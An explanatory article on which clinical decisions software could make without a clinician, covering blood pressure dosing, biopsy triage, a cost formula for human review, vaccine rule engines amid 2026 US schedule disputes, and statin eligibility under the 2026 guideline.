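Blood pressure treatment is well suited to delegation. Paul Testa, one of the two NYU leaders, says that getting a patient to the target can take six to nine months, mostly because each small change in medication requires another contact with a clinician. These changes follow established guidelines. NYU has built an assistant for this work, but for now a person approves each change.

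In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) consider intensive care a poor candidate for delegation because its patients vary so much and need adjustments in real time. No protocol can list every combination of failing organs and competing drugs.

A practical check is to give several clinicians the same guideline and patient record and see whether they reach the same decision. If they don't, the guideline leaves something to judgement, and whoever programs the software will have to make that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

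### Facts the software can check

Jia and colleagues also give the example of software that reads biopsies from the large bowel, 30% to 40% of which are normal. The software first rejects slides that are blurred or folded. If it confidently rates a biopsy as normal, and the doctor who took the sample saw nothing abnormal through the endoscope, the software could issue the report alone. If the doctor saw something abnormal, a pathologist reads the slide. This decision is suitable for delegation because the endoscopy finding doesn't depend on the software and can contradict its rating. Two members of the team co-founded the company Histofy, so they have a commercial interest in this kind of AI.

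The same software would fail for a patient who has had a bone marrow transplant. Such patients can develop graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. The disease is too rare for the software to have learned to recognise it, so Jia and colleagues would send these slides to a pathologist. That works only if the information sent with the slide includes the transplant.

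*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) proposes a way for software to detect gaps in its information. When a language model is ready to submit a diagnosis, the system hides the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, then has the same model rate, on a five-level scale, whether the collected facts are enough to support a diagnosis. If the score is too low, the case can go to a clinician. This check should detect that a blood test any doctor would expect is missing, but it is less likely to detect that the patient had a transplant nobody mentioned.

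### Mistakes that come to light

Dosing errors with blood pressure drugs show up within weeks. Too low a dose leaves the readings high, and too high a dose pushes them too low or makes the patient dizzy. But catching these errors depends on the patient continuing to take readings. Someone who fainted and stopped using the cuff sends no data, and a poorly designed program could treat the missing readings as a sign that the dose is right.

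Reading biopsies is poorly suited to delegation because if software wrongly reports one as normal, the disease may stay hidden until it causes symptoms. A clinic can partly fix this by having pathologists reread a random sample of the slides that the software reported as normal each week. They would find the software's typical errors much sooner, though usually too late for some of the patients affected.

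### Someone to pass the case to

*What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) describes a renewal for someone whose condition has been stable for years. The software could handle that, but it should pass the case to a clinician if the patient's kidney function has recently worsened or another drug has been added. A clinic is ready to delegate such renewals if a pharmacist or doctor picks up these cases the same day, but not if they sit unopened in an inbox until Monday, when the patient may have run out of pills.

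Brown and Yamoah say that before buying a diagnostic system, health services should check that a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect until a human has reviewed it. They consider this a basic requirement, however accurate the system is. The rule works well for tuberculosis screening, where a day's wait usually does little harm, but a fully automatic defibrillator couldn't meet it. It is also hardest to follow where clinicians are scarcest, which is often where autonomous software could help most.

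### When is review worth having?

A decision should meet each critical criterion, even if its average across all the criteria is high. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, proves that one system can have a better average score than another and still do worse on a critical measure. The paper therefore requires software to pass each critical check separately before working unsupervised. Similarly, chemotherapy dosing may have a written protocol, good laboratory data and an oncologist on call, and still be unsuitable for delegation because an overdose can kill the patient.

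Defibrillators also do not meet the severity criterion for delegation, since a missed shock can be fatal. Yet hardly anyone wants a cardiologist to approve each shock, because the approval would come too late. Whether to add a reviewer depends on what the reviewer could achieve, as well as on how bad an error would be.

This too can be put as a formula. Let p be the AI's error rate and L the harm of an error that nobody catches. Without review, the average harm per case is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share s of the errors prevents p × s × L of it. But reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturn a share f of the AI's correct decisions, and each reversal does harm h, they add (1 − p) × f × h. Each review also has a cost c, which includes the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay. So review pays if

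p × s × L > (1 − p) × f × h + c.

In this example with invented numbers, the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and the reviewer catches half of these errors. Each uncaught error does 20 units of harm. The reviewer also overturns 2% of the correct decisions, doing one unit of harm each time, and each review costs 0.05 units.

| Case | Harm prevented by review | Harm and cost added by review | Does review pay? |
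|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.10 | 0.07 | Yes |
| AI makes half as many errors (p = 0.005) | 0.05 | 0.07 | No |
| Reviewer catches fewer errors (s = 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.07 | No |

With the other starting values unchanged, review stops paying once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.7%.

In the bottom row, review is no longer worthwhile, even though the AI has not improved and still does 0.20 units of harm per case without a reviewer. A hospital in that position should look for a better reviewer or reconsider using the AI. The formula only compares the AI with and without review. Whether the AI should make the decision at all depends on how it compares with the care patients would otherwise get.

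The financial paper derives a very similar rule and concludes that no single confidence cutoff suits every decision, because the costs of errors and reviews vary. If the software's confidence is well calibrated, a clinic can review only the cases where the software is most likely to be wrong. With the starting values above, those would be the cases with more than a 0.7% chance of error.

The share of errors a reviewer catches also varies. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises with time spent, but more and more slowly. As the AI improves, a sensible checker spends less time on each case. In this model, a better AI therefore saves time without reducing the number of errors that get through, until the AI is so good that checking isn't worthwhile.

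Trusting the AI too much can waste more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, and missing one wastes ten hours. With a fairly error-prone AI, a checker who thinks it is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per task, but ends up 33.5 minutes worse off once missed errors are counted. In Lijo's model, people choose how long to check by weighing the time spent checking against the time lost to missed errors, but a tired doctor at the end of a clinic may not do this.

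Experiments are needed to find out how well real clinicians perform as reviewers. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 article in JAMA, argues that humans who step in to correct a strong AI are likely to make its decisions worse. In the formula's terms, these reviewers would catch few errors and overturn too many correct decisions.

The formula also leaves out a benefit of review, which is that doctors learn from easy cases. Jia and colleagues worry that pathologists who rarely see normal tissue could start to see disease where there is none. They also warn that, as with chest X-rays, software would mostly handle the quickest cases, so the share of work saved would be smaller than the share of cases removed.

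### Small harms and shared faults

Errors in a decision that seems low-stakes for each patient can still add up to substantial harm across many patients. If a faulty update raised each patient's chance of a hospital stay by one in 10,000, no doctor would notice, but it would cause about 300 extra stays across three million patients.

Something similar happened in England with QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. ClinRisk developed it, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, a records system for general practitioners. Some scores came out too high and others too low. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some clinical codes were missing from the calculator before it became part of SystmOne, and that mistakes in translating codes between coding systems added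 to the problem. The fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients at about 2,600 practices. It could date back to 2009, but TPP identified it only in April 2016.

The errors in QRISK2 scores came from details the software had filled in from patients' records, not from the formula. NHS England's letter to practices, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, explains that doctors who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details got unaffected scores. Most errors were small and mattered mainly when they moved someone across the treatment threshold. The MHRA (2016), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, judged the overall risk to be low. But some errors were hard to undo. A few patients on statins had corrected scores below the threshold, but the drug had already lowered their cholesterol, so no one could tell what their risk would have been without it.

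QRISK2 was a decision support tool, and doctors made every one of these decisions. A GP who sees a score of 9% has no easy way to tell that it should be 12%, so reviewing cases one at a time is a poor defence against this kind of fault. Running the same patients through the built-in calculator and the unaffected online version would have been a better check. Pan and colleagues argue that individual doctors can rarely detect bias from single cases either, and they rely mainly on audits to find it.

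Whether a decision is low-stakes depends on the harm to each patient, the number of patients affected per day and the number of days before someone notices. Releasing an update to a few clinics first reduces the number of patients affected per day while people look for problems. But mistakes in shared software are also easier to trace. TPP could produce lists of the affected patients with new scores, which nobody could have done if 2,600 practices had each made their own arithmetic mistakes.

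A second AI may not be a reliable check on the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are larger or come from the same company. A second model that is right 95% of the time could therefore catch far fewer than 95% of the first one's errors.

Different hospitals could also use different systems. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine the objections to using one algorithm for every decision in a field. They doubt that doing so makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, but agree that several algorithms provide more information than one. Their argument assumes that the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives. If one dosing system is clearly safer than the rest, it is hard to justify giving some patients a worse one for the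 sake of variety.

### What the patient wants

A decision is suitable for delegation only if the patient's values are unlikely to change the right answer. Treating a blood clot for the first three months passes this test, because the risk of another clot is so high, and treatment works so well, that nearly everyone without a contraindication would choose it. Whether to continue afterwards fails, because the answer depends on how bad the patient considers a bleed compared with a clot. If she considers them equally bad, continuing is worthwhile when her risk of another clot is above 5.9%. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that most patients consider a bleed about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers this threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%. A patient with a 3% risk would therefore be right to stop treatment if she shares the majority's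 view, but right to continue if she would accept 22 bleeds.

The physicians James Weinstein, who works for Microsoft, and Ogan Gurel argue in the Los Angeles Times that AI can't address the question of what matters most to a patient. They estimate that about a quarter of US healthcare spending involves decisions in which preferences meaningfully affect the outcome. In one of their examples, an AI symptom checker favoured an invasive procedure for a retired teacher with an abnormal heart rhythm. The teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those goals better.

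But software can ask about preferences. If a symptom checker had asked the teacher about recovery time and travel, it would have gathered the same information as the doctors. For rivaroxaban, software could ask how many bleeds a patient would accept to avoid one clot, and use the answer to set the threshold. It could also spend longer on the question than most doctors can in an appointment.

That answers only part of the objection. Many people have no ready answer to a question about bleeds and clots, and what they say can change with the wording. On NDTV, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Marcus can't bear to leave a cancer untreated and chooses treatment, despite the risks of incontinence and changes to his sexual function. Tomás chooses monitoring, partly because he saw a friend diminished by radiation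 and partly because he has advanced heart failure. A questionnaire might never bring up his feelings about radiation, but his doctor has known him for years.

Asking patients what they prefer works best when they can picture the options or try one. A woman who worries about the side effects of a blood pressure pill could take it for a month and stop if she feels worse. A patient can't try out prostate surgery, so if he is unsure about a choice like that, the decision should go to a clinician.

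Patients can also refuse a treatment they don't want, which gives them some protection if software misjudges their preferences, but not if it decides against a treatment without telling them. When a case is near the threshold for treatment, the software should therefore offer the treatment or pass the case to a clinician.

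## Could software decide who gets which vaccine?

Routine vaccination is a strong candidate for delegation to software. Which vaccines someone needs depends mostly on their age, past doses and a list of medical conditions, whereas the decision to prescribe a statin depends on an estimate of future risk. Clinics, pharmacies and state immunization registries in the United States already use software to work out which doses are due, but a person then acts on the answer.

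### How the software works it out

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get each vaccine. The committee writes its recommendations in ordinary prose for clinicians. Developers used to translate them into code separately, and their programs often gave different results. In 2011 the CDC brought together an expert panel to help produce a common translation. The current version, the CDC's *Logic Specification for ACIP Recommendations v4.6* (December 2024), describes a rule engine.

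The specification keeps the rules separate from the data. For example, one rule compares the patient's age at each dose with the minimum age, and a separate file lists the minimum age for each vaccine. When a recommendation changes, developers can usually update the file without changing the rules. The CDC publishes these files as spreadsheets for people and in a second format for machines. If the two conflict, the spreadsheet counts as correct, so a program that reads the machine format could use a value that the CDC considers wrong.

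The engine starts by matching the patient's record to a series of required doses. FHIR-FLI's *The Cicada Vaccine Forecasting Engine and Guide* explains that a required dose is satisfied only when a dose in the record meets all its criteria. In an earlier version of the specification, the CDC's *Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi)* (2024), the engine first checks the patient's age at the time of the dose, then the interval since the previous one, then possible interference from another vaccine, and finally whether the product was suitable. To work out what the patient needs now, it then looks for evidence of immunity, screens for contraindications and calculates when the next dose is due.

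Suppose a girl born on 10 March 2025 got her first measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine on 1 March 2026. The dose doesn't count, because the minimum age is 12 months and she was nine days short, which is outside the four-day grace period. (At that age, antibodies from her mother may still block the vaccine.) If she visits a clinic on 20 March, a program that checked only her age would list MMR as due. But MMR is a live vaccine, made from weakened viruses, and the repeat has to come at least 28 days after the invalid dose, so it isn't due until 29 March. The chickenpox vaccine has to wait until then too, because two live vaccines must be given either on the same day or at least 28 days apart. Her hepatitis A vaccine isn't live and can be given on 20 March.

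Suppose a 44-year-old man is having chemotherapy for lymphoma and has no record of an MMR dose or of immunity to measles. MMR would be due based on his age and history, but the software rules it out when it checks for contraindications, because the weakened measles virus in the vaccine can cause a fatal infection in someone whose immunity is severely weakened. The same chemotherapy makes a shingles vaccine due, since he had chickenpox as a child and people with weakened immunity qualify from 19, while healthy adults start at 50. The shingles vaccine now used in the US contains no live virus. If his treatment is missing from the record, the software will get both answers wrong. Even with a full record, his oncologist should choose when to give the shingles vaccine between rounds of chemotherapy, because the best timing is hard to put in a rule.

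Developers can check vaccine recommendation software against two spreadsheets of test cases. According to the CDC's *Clinical Decision Support for Immunization (CDSi)*, one covers routine recommendations by age, and the other covers conditions that create immunity, rule out a vaccine or add a reason to give one. Software that passes applies the schedule correctly to those cases, but the tests don't check whether a real patient's record is complete.

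A language model adds little to rules this explicit, but it could turn a photograph of a vaccination card into a list of dates. Suppose the girl's card came from Europe and reads 01/03/2026, meaning 1 March. If the model reads the date in the American format, as 3 January, the engine will calculate that 28 days have passed and list MMR as due on 20 March, only 19 days after the real dose. Her second dose would then be too early to count, and she would need a third. Developers could look for such errors by giving the model the CDC's test cases as photographed cards and free text, several times each, instead of as tables.

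### Vaccinating without a doctor's review

Hospitals let software order vaccines long before language models existed. In a randomized trial published in 2004, Dexter and colleagues used a hospital computer to find inpatients eligible for flu and pneumococcal vaccines. For some medical teams, the computer showed the doctors a reminder with an order to sign. For the others, it sent a standing order directly to the nurses when the patient was about to go home.

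| Eligible patients who got the vaccine | Reminder to the doctor | Standing order |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | 30% | 42% |
| Pneumococcal | 31% | 51% |

The doctors who got reminders received the same software recommendations. Some may have had good reasons to decline for certain patients, but randomization should have spread those patients evenly between the groups. Most of the gap in vaccination rates probably came from busy doctors who never got around to placing the order. But the trial only counted vaccinations, and with fewer than 4,000 patients it was too small to detect rare harms.

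The evidence on pharmacists is weaker. Nova Scotia let them give free flu vaccines from 2013, and Isenor and colleagues found that coverage rose from about 36% to 42% in the first season. The study had no comparison group, so worry about that year's flu could explain part of the rise. The same researchers reviewed 14 studies of pharmacists who gave vaccines. Coverage was higher with the pharmacists in all 14, but many of the studies weren't randomized.

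This evidence supports vaccinating patients without a doctor, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody checked the patient, because a nurse or pharmacist was still there. Vaccination requires a recommendation, a legal authorization and usually an injection, and software could take over one of these without the others. In Dexter and colleagues' hospital, the computer made the recommendation, a signed protocol authorized the vaccination and a nurse gave the injection.

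The person giving the vaccine is also the last check on the software's decision. The CDC's specification leaves out precautions, which are reasons to consider waiting, such as a moderate or severe illness. Software that follows it would list a flu vaccine as due for someone with a fever of 39.5°C, but a nurse would probably notice the fever. Someone trained should be present anyway, because about one dose in a million causes anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction.

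In 2024 the FDA approved a nasal spray flu vaccine that people can use at home without a clinician present. The customer fills in a medical questionnaire online, and a licensed prescriber reviews it before the pharmacy sends the spray. Software could easily apply the eligibility criteria in the prescriber's place. But the spray contains live virus, so the answers about weakened immunity matter, and without the prescriber the questionnaire would be the only check.

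Even if the software recommends the right vaccine, the patient still has to consent. US law requires vaccinators to provide an information sheet before most routine vaccines, and software could show the sheet, answer questions and record consent. A parent usually has to consent for a child, so the software would also need to establish who is answering. A nurse who sees that a patient is confused or under pressure from a relative can stop the vaccination.

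### Facts missing from the record

Registries hold records for about 98% of American children under six, according to the CDC. That figure counts any child with at least two recorded vaccinations, so it can include children with most doses missing.

A dose missing from the record usually leads to an unnecessary repeat, which for most vaccines means a sore arm and a wasted dose. Adults are harder to assess because their childhood records are often on paper or gone. According to HLN Consulting's *Release Notes*, when an adult has no polio vaccination history, the company's open-source engine attaches a note that most adults who grew up in the United States can assume they were vaccinated as children. A clinician can weigh that note, but software acting alone would need a firm rule, such as asking where the patient grew up and accepting the answer.

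A medical condition missing from the record can be far more dangerous. Immunization registries mainly hold vaccinations, and a pharmacy may have no record of the lymphoma patient's treatment at a hospital. Its software would then list MMR as due, and a patient who got the shot could die from infection with the vaccine virus.

An unreported pregnancy is less worrying. Pregnancy is a contraindication to MMR because rubella can cause severe birth defects, but the danger from the vaccine is theoretical. Between 1971 and 1989 the CDC followed 321 women who weren't immune to rubella and were vaccinated against it within three months of conception. None of their babies had the defects that rubella causes.

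Questions about immunity need the most care. Someone taking a drug for arthritis may not know that it suppresses the immune system, so software should ask patients to name their drugs. If a patient is unsure about their immunity, the software should refer them to a clinician before they receive any live vaccine. This uncertainty matters much less for a flu injection, which contains no live virus.

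Some missing facts are not about the patient. The specification excludes outbreak recommendations, which matters in 2026 because the CDC had recorded 5,182 measles cases in 45 states by 6 November, according to *Trump Officials to Miss His Vaccine Recommendation Deadline*, a Bloomberg report in Mint. In an outbreak, a local health department may advise an extra MMR dose from the age of six months. A baby that age is too young under the routine rules, so someone has to tell the software about the outbreak.

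### When the rule is to have a conversation

The US schedule puts some vaccines in a category called shared clinical decision-making. Unlike routine vaccines, which are given by default unless there is a contraindication, these have no default. The patient decides together with a health care provider, who can be a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. One example is the meningitis B vaccine for healthy people aged 16 to 23. Sensible people choose differently about it because the disease is very rare but can kill within a day, and the vaccine's protection fades within a few years.

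A rule engine can only flag that the conversation is due. A language model could hold it, and might explain the odds more patiently than a busy pharmacist. Software may do this well if the only aim is to inform the patient, but it doesn't replace the provider if a professional is also meant to notice what the patient hasn't mentioned and share responsibility for the choice. The CDC's definition requires a provider in either case.

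Officials can also move a vaccine into this category. In January 2026 the CDC moved several childhood vaccines out of the routine group and into risk-based or shared decision-making categories, according to BlackDoctor's *What Changed in the CDC's 2026 Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. The US health department presents its vaccine policy as informed parental choice. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* argues that parents always had the final decision and that the new label only adds confusion. When a vaccine moves to shared decision-making, software that would have listed it as due for a child would instead list it as something to discuss. If the category determines what software may decide, officials can take a decision away from software by changing the label, without any new evidence about the vaccine.

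The 2024 specification left out shared decisions. CDC data files from August 2026, which the American Immunization Registry Association (AIRA) lists in *Clinical Decision Support*, now label each recommendation as routine, high-risk or shared. A program can use the label to send shared decisions to a clinician.

### Whose schedule should it follow?

Until 2025, American developers could treat the federal schedule as the answer to who should get which vaccine. In June of that year the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and chose replacements (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). By January 2026 the government had cut its routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 13 to 7 (Kates and Bell, 2026, *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*). The American Academy of Pediatrics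 (AAP) responded that month with its own schedule, which covers 18 diseases and, according to CIDRAP, was endorsed by twelve major medical organizations. By 10 March, 29 states and the District of Columbia had announced that they would depart from federal guidance on childhood vaccines, according to The Keystone's *Pennsylvania among 29 states and DC that now reject federal vaccine guidance*.

On 16 March a federal judge suspended the January schedule, the new members' appointments and all their votes, as Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains. The judge found that the government had bypassed the required procedures. The government's lawyers had argued that ACIP only gives advice and that the US recommended unusually many vaccines by international standards. According to Legis1, the ruling mostly returned the federal schedules to their January 2025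 versions.

The federal schedule in force in late 2026 is therefore largely one that the administration tried to replace, and it may not last. At an appeal hearing in October, judges questioned the basis for suspending the appointments (Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*). In August, President Trump signed an order that calls for fewer childhood vaccine recommendations and separate measles, mumps and rubella shots, and presses states to loosen their requirements (Mosbergen's *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, 2026). KFF expected no immediate or sweeping effect (*The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, 2026). Mint reports that in early November, health officials were about to miss the order's deadline for a plan.

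Until December 2025, the federal government recommended vaccinating every newborn against hepatitis B. On 16 December, it stopped recommending a routine birth dose for babies whose mothers had tested negative. In March, the court suspended the vote behind that change. A program that immediately adopted each change in federal policy would have gone from "due" to "discuss" and back to "due" within three months for babies with identical records.

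Real programs don't always update on the day the rules change. According to AIRA, the CDC's August data files reversed earlier changes to the rules for flu and for MMRV, which combines the MMR and chickenpox vaccines, because of the court's ruling. The judge had ruled about five months earlier. A program that relied only on the CDC's files may have applied suspended recommendations in the meantime.

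A state registry or a software company often chooses which vaccine schedule the software follows. HLN Consulting's *Clinical Guidelines* list whose recommendations its engine follows for each vaccine. For hepatitis B, the engine follows the AAP and the American Academy of Family Physicians, and it stopped following the CDC after November 2025. AIRA has begun to publish data files based on the medical societies' schedules, starting in September 2026 with flu, COVID-19 and RSV, a respiratory virus dangerous for babies. It has no test cases for them yet, so developers can't check their work against a published standard as they can with the CDC's schedule. AIRA's *IIS Validation Measures and Tests* states that a registry's recommendations should follow ACIP, so a registry that switched to the AAP's schedule would fail wherever the two differ.

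Federal and medical-society guidance agree on vaccines for polio, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease, tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough, among others, according to HLN Consulting's list. Software could work out each patient's recommendation under both schedules and act without a clinician's review only when the two match. When they differ, a named health official should choose which schedule to use, as doctors already do under their own names when they sign standing orders. Patients should be able to see which schedule produced their recommendation.

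New vaccines pose a different problem because there may be no rule for software to apply. ACIP wasn't functioning and had issued no recommendation for a flu vaccine that the FDA approved in August 2026, so one patient's insurer declined to cover it, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*. Some states also don't let pharmacists give a vaccine that ACIP hasn't recommended, as UA.News reports in *У США не видають нових рекомендацій щодо вакцин*, citing The Guardian. Even if software correctly identified a patient who would benefit from such a vaccine, a pharmacist in one of those states couldn't give the dose.

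England has one vaccination schedule, so a developer there has a single set of rules to program, and each change takes effect nationwide on one date. An expert committee, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, advises the government, which generally has to carry out its recommendations for national programmes if they are cost-effective. On 1 January 2026, MMRV replaced MMR across the National Health Service, with doses at 12 and 18 months. National guidance also has a firm rule for missing records, which is to assume that the patient hasn't had the vaccine unless there is a written or reliable spoken history.

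That makes the English schedule easier to automate, but not necessarily better. American toddlers have had routine chickenpox vaccines since the 1990s. For about thirty years, software that correctly followed each country's schedule would have marked that vaccine as due for American toddlers but not for most English children. England also keeps a clinician in the process. Only registered professionals such as nurses and pharmacists can use a patient group direction, England's version of a standing order, and they must assess each patient themselves.

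### A verdict for each type of decision

| Decision | Could software make it alone? |
|---|---|
| Which past doses count, and when the next is due | Yes, if a rule engine does the calculation and someone can correct the dates |
| A routine vaccine that isn't live, where the schedules agree | Yes, after questions about past reactions and current illness |
| A live vaccine | Only if reliable records or clear answers rule out weakened immunity and pregnancy |
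| A vaccine recommended because of a medical condition | Yes, if the diagnosis is certain and the timing is simple |
| A vaccine on which official schedules disagree | Only after a named official has chosen the schedule |
| Shared clinical decision-making | No, under the current US definition |
| An extra or early dose in an outbreak | Only after the health department has set the criteria |

Flu injections for adults at a pharmacy would be a sensible place to start. Nearly every adult qualifies each year, the vaccine isn't live, and an unnecessary dose does little harm. The pharmacist would still give the injection and watch for a reaction, but wouldn't have to decide whether the customer should have it.

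## Could software decide who should take a statin?

Statins are cheap pills that lower LDL cholesterol by blocking some of the liver's cholesterol production. LDL cholesterol builds up as plaque in the arteries and can lead to a heart attack or stroke. *FDA approves a first-of-its-kind pill to cut cholesterol in high-risk patients* (Perrone, 2026) calls statins the cornerstone of treatment, though many people need a second drug to reach their LDL target. For someone who has never had a heart attack or stroke, the decision depends on their predicted risk of one over the next ten years or more.

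### From a risk estimate to a recommendation

In March 2026, the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* replaced the 2018 US guideline. Under it, clinicians should estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with PREVENT, the calculator also used in the blood pressure guideline. The basic version needs the patient's age, sex, body mass index, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, smoking and diabetes status, and whether they already take a statin or blood pressure drugs. Most of this is in an ordinary medical record, so software could easily do this step.

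The next step is to compare the estimate with a cutoff. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton) gives the cutoffs for people aged 30 to 79 with no known artery disease and an LDL between 70 and 189 mg/dL.

| Ten-year risk | The guideline's advice |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Healthier habits; a statin is reasonable at ages 30 to 59 if LDL is at least 160 or 30-year risk is at least 10% |
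| 3% to just under 5% | Consider a statin after the clinician and patient discuss it |
| 5% to just under 10% | Start a statin of at least moderate strength |
| 10% or more | Start a high-strength statin |

The guideline also recommends that clinicians consider factors outside the equation, especially for patients whose estimated risk is between 3% and 5%. A parent's early heart attack, a chronic inflammatory disease, early menopause or preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) can each favor treatment. If the decision is still uncertain, a CT scan can measure calcium in the heart's arteries, and a score of zero can justify waiting. Software can record all of these facts, but the guideline leaves clinicians to judge how much each one should count, so a programmer would have to invent the weights.

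The software would also have to check for contraindications and drug interactions. People with liver failure should not take a statin, and most women should stop during pregnancy. Cyclosporine, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, raises the level of rosuvastatin in the blood, which increases the risk of muscle damage. The list of interactions also changes. In April 2026 the FDA approved a revised label for Crestor, the original brand of rosuvastatin. The approval letter wrongly listed the blood thinner clopidogrel among the revisions to the drug-interactions section, so a program that updated its rules from the letter before the FDA corrected it would have included the error.

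Finally, the patient has to want the drug, because a statin only works if they keep taking it, usually for life.

In England, NICE tells doctors to offer a statin at a ten-year risk of 10% or more, calculated with QRISK3, the successor to the calculator that went wrong in general practices. This looks stricter than the American rule, but QRISK3 includes angina and "mini-strokes" in the risk it estimates and PREVENT doesn't, so the same person will tend to get a higher number from QRISK3. QRISK3 also uses ethnicity and postcode, while PREVENT doesn't use race. A developer therefore can't apply one country's cutoff to the other's equation. NICE also tells doctors not to rule out a statin for someone below 10% who understands the choice and wants one, so the cutoff doesn't bar anyone from treatment.

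### What the patient gains

Suppose a 58-year-old man has an 8% risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and a statin would cut that risk by a quarter, to 6%. With a reduction of two percentage points, doctors would have to treat 50 men like him for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke. The other 49 would each take about 3,650 pills with no detectable benefit, since some would have stayed well without the drug and others would have a heart attack or stroke despite it.

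A moderate statin dose can realistically reduce the rate of major vascular events by a quarter. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, which pools the large statin trials, found that each drop of 1 mmol/L (about 39 mg/dL) in LDL lowers that rate by roughly a fifth. In one study of people who took a low dose of rosuvastatin without a prescription, LDL fell by an average of 51 mg/dL, which would imply a reduction of about 27%.

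Near a cutoff, a small change in risk can change the recommendation while barely changing the benefit. At a risk of 4.9%, 82 people need treatment for ten years to prevent one event, compared with 78 at 5.1%. That difference is unlikely to matter to a patient, but under the US guideline it changes the recommendation from discussing a statin to prescribing one. A slightly higher blood pressure reading could move someone across the cutoff.

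### A new equation, a different answer

The 2018 guideline used the older pooled cohort equations and recommended a statin once estimated risk reached 7.5%. Those equations often overestimated risk. According to Guideline Central's pocket edition of the new guideline, PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower. The table shows two patients, assuming that PREVENT's estimate for each is 45% lower than the older one.

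| Patient's risk | Old equation, 7.5% cutoff | PREVENT, 7.5% cutoff | PREVENT, 5% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% on the old equation, 4.4% on PREVENT | Statin | No statin | Discuss |
| 10% on the old equation, 5.5% on PREVENT | Statin | No statin | Statin |

Neither patient's health has changed. If 4.4% is the better estimate of the first patient's risk, his benefit from a statin was always closer to one percentage point than two, and 91 people like him would need treatment to prevent one event.

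*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many people this affects, using health surveys of 24,199 adults aged 30 to 79. The estimate counts everyone who takes a statin or meets the criteria for one. Switching to PREVENT and keeping the 7.5% cutoff would remove 10.4 million Americans from that group. Lowering the cutoff to 5% would bring back 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million.

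That calculation includes only the guideline's firmest recommendations. If the weaker ones, where a statin is "reasonable", are included, the number of people eligible rises by 20.8 million instead of falling, compared with the equivalent advice from 2018. Most of them qualify through the new 30-year estimate. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reported a separate analysis that put the increase at nearly 25 million. Diao and colleagues calculated that the firm recommendations call for statins in 41% of adults aged 30 to 79, and that adding the weaker ones raises this to 59%. Health systems haven't settled on which to follow, so software at two hospitals could apply the same guideline and give opposite answers for tens of millions of people.

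The changes also affect Black adults more than white adults. Under the firm recommendations, the share of Black adults in the group drops by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for white adults, probably because the old equations assigned Black patients a higher risk and PREVENT doesn't use race. Black Americans die of cardiovascular disease at higher rates, and those who qualify for a statin are already less likely to take one. A doctor who knows this might look harder for other reasons to treat, while a rule engine would apply the new equation to everyone on the day of the update. Before releasing an update, a developer should run the old and new versions on the same records and show a named clinician which patients get a different answer.

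The choice of cutoff is partly a matter of judgement. Guideline Central's edition gives two reasons for starting at 3%. The first is about patients, because in trials the benefits of statins outweighed the harms from about that level of risk. The second is about keeping practice steady, because the new cutoff covers about as many adults as the old equation did at 5%. The US Preventive Services Task Force, another official source of advice, looked at much the same evidence in 2022 and recommended statins from a risk of 10%, calculated with the old equations.

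### Clear cases and borderline ones

Some patients don't need an exact risk estimate. People who have had a heart attack, for example, are at such high risk of another that the precise figure doesn't affect the decision. If their risk is 30% over ten years, reducing it by a quarter prevents one event for every 13 people treated. The guideline also recommends the strongest statin a patient can tolerate when LDL is 190 or higher, whatever their calculated risk. It supports treatment from the age of 40 for people with diabetes, moderate kidney disease or HIV, because trials found a benefit for them at lower levels of risk.

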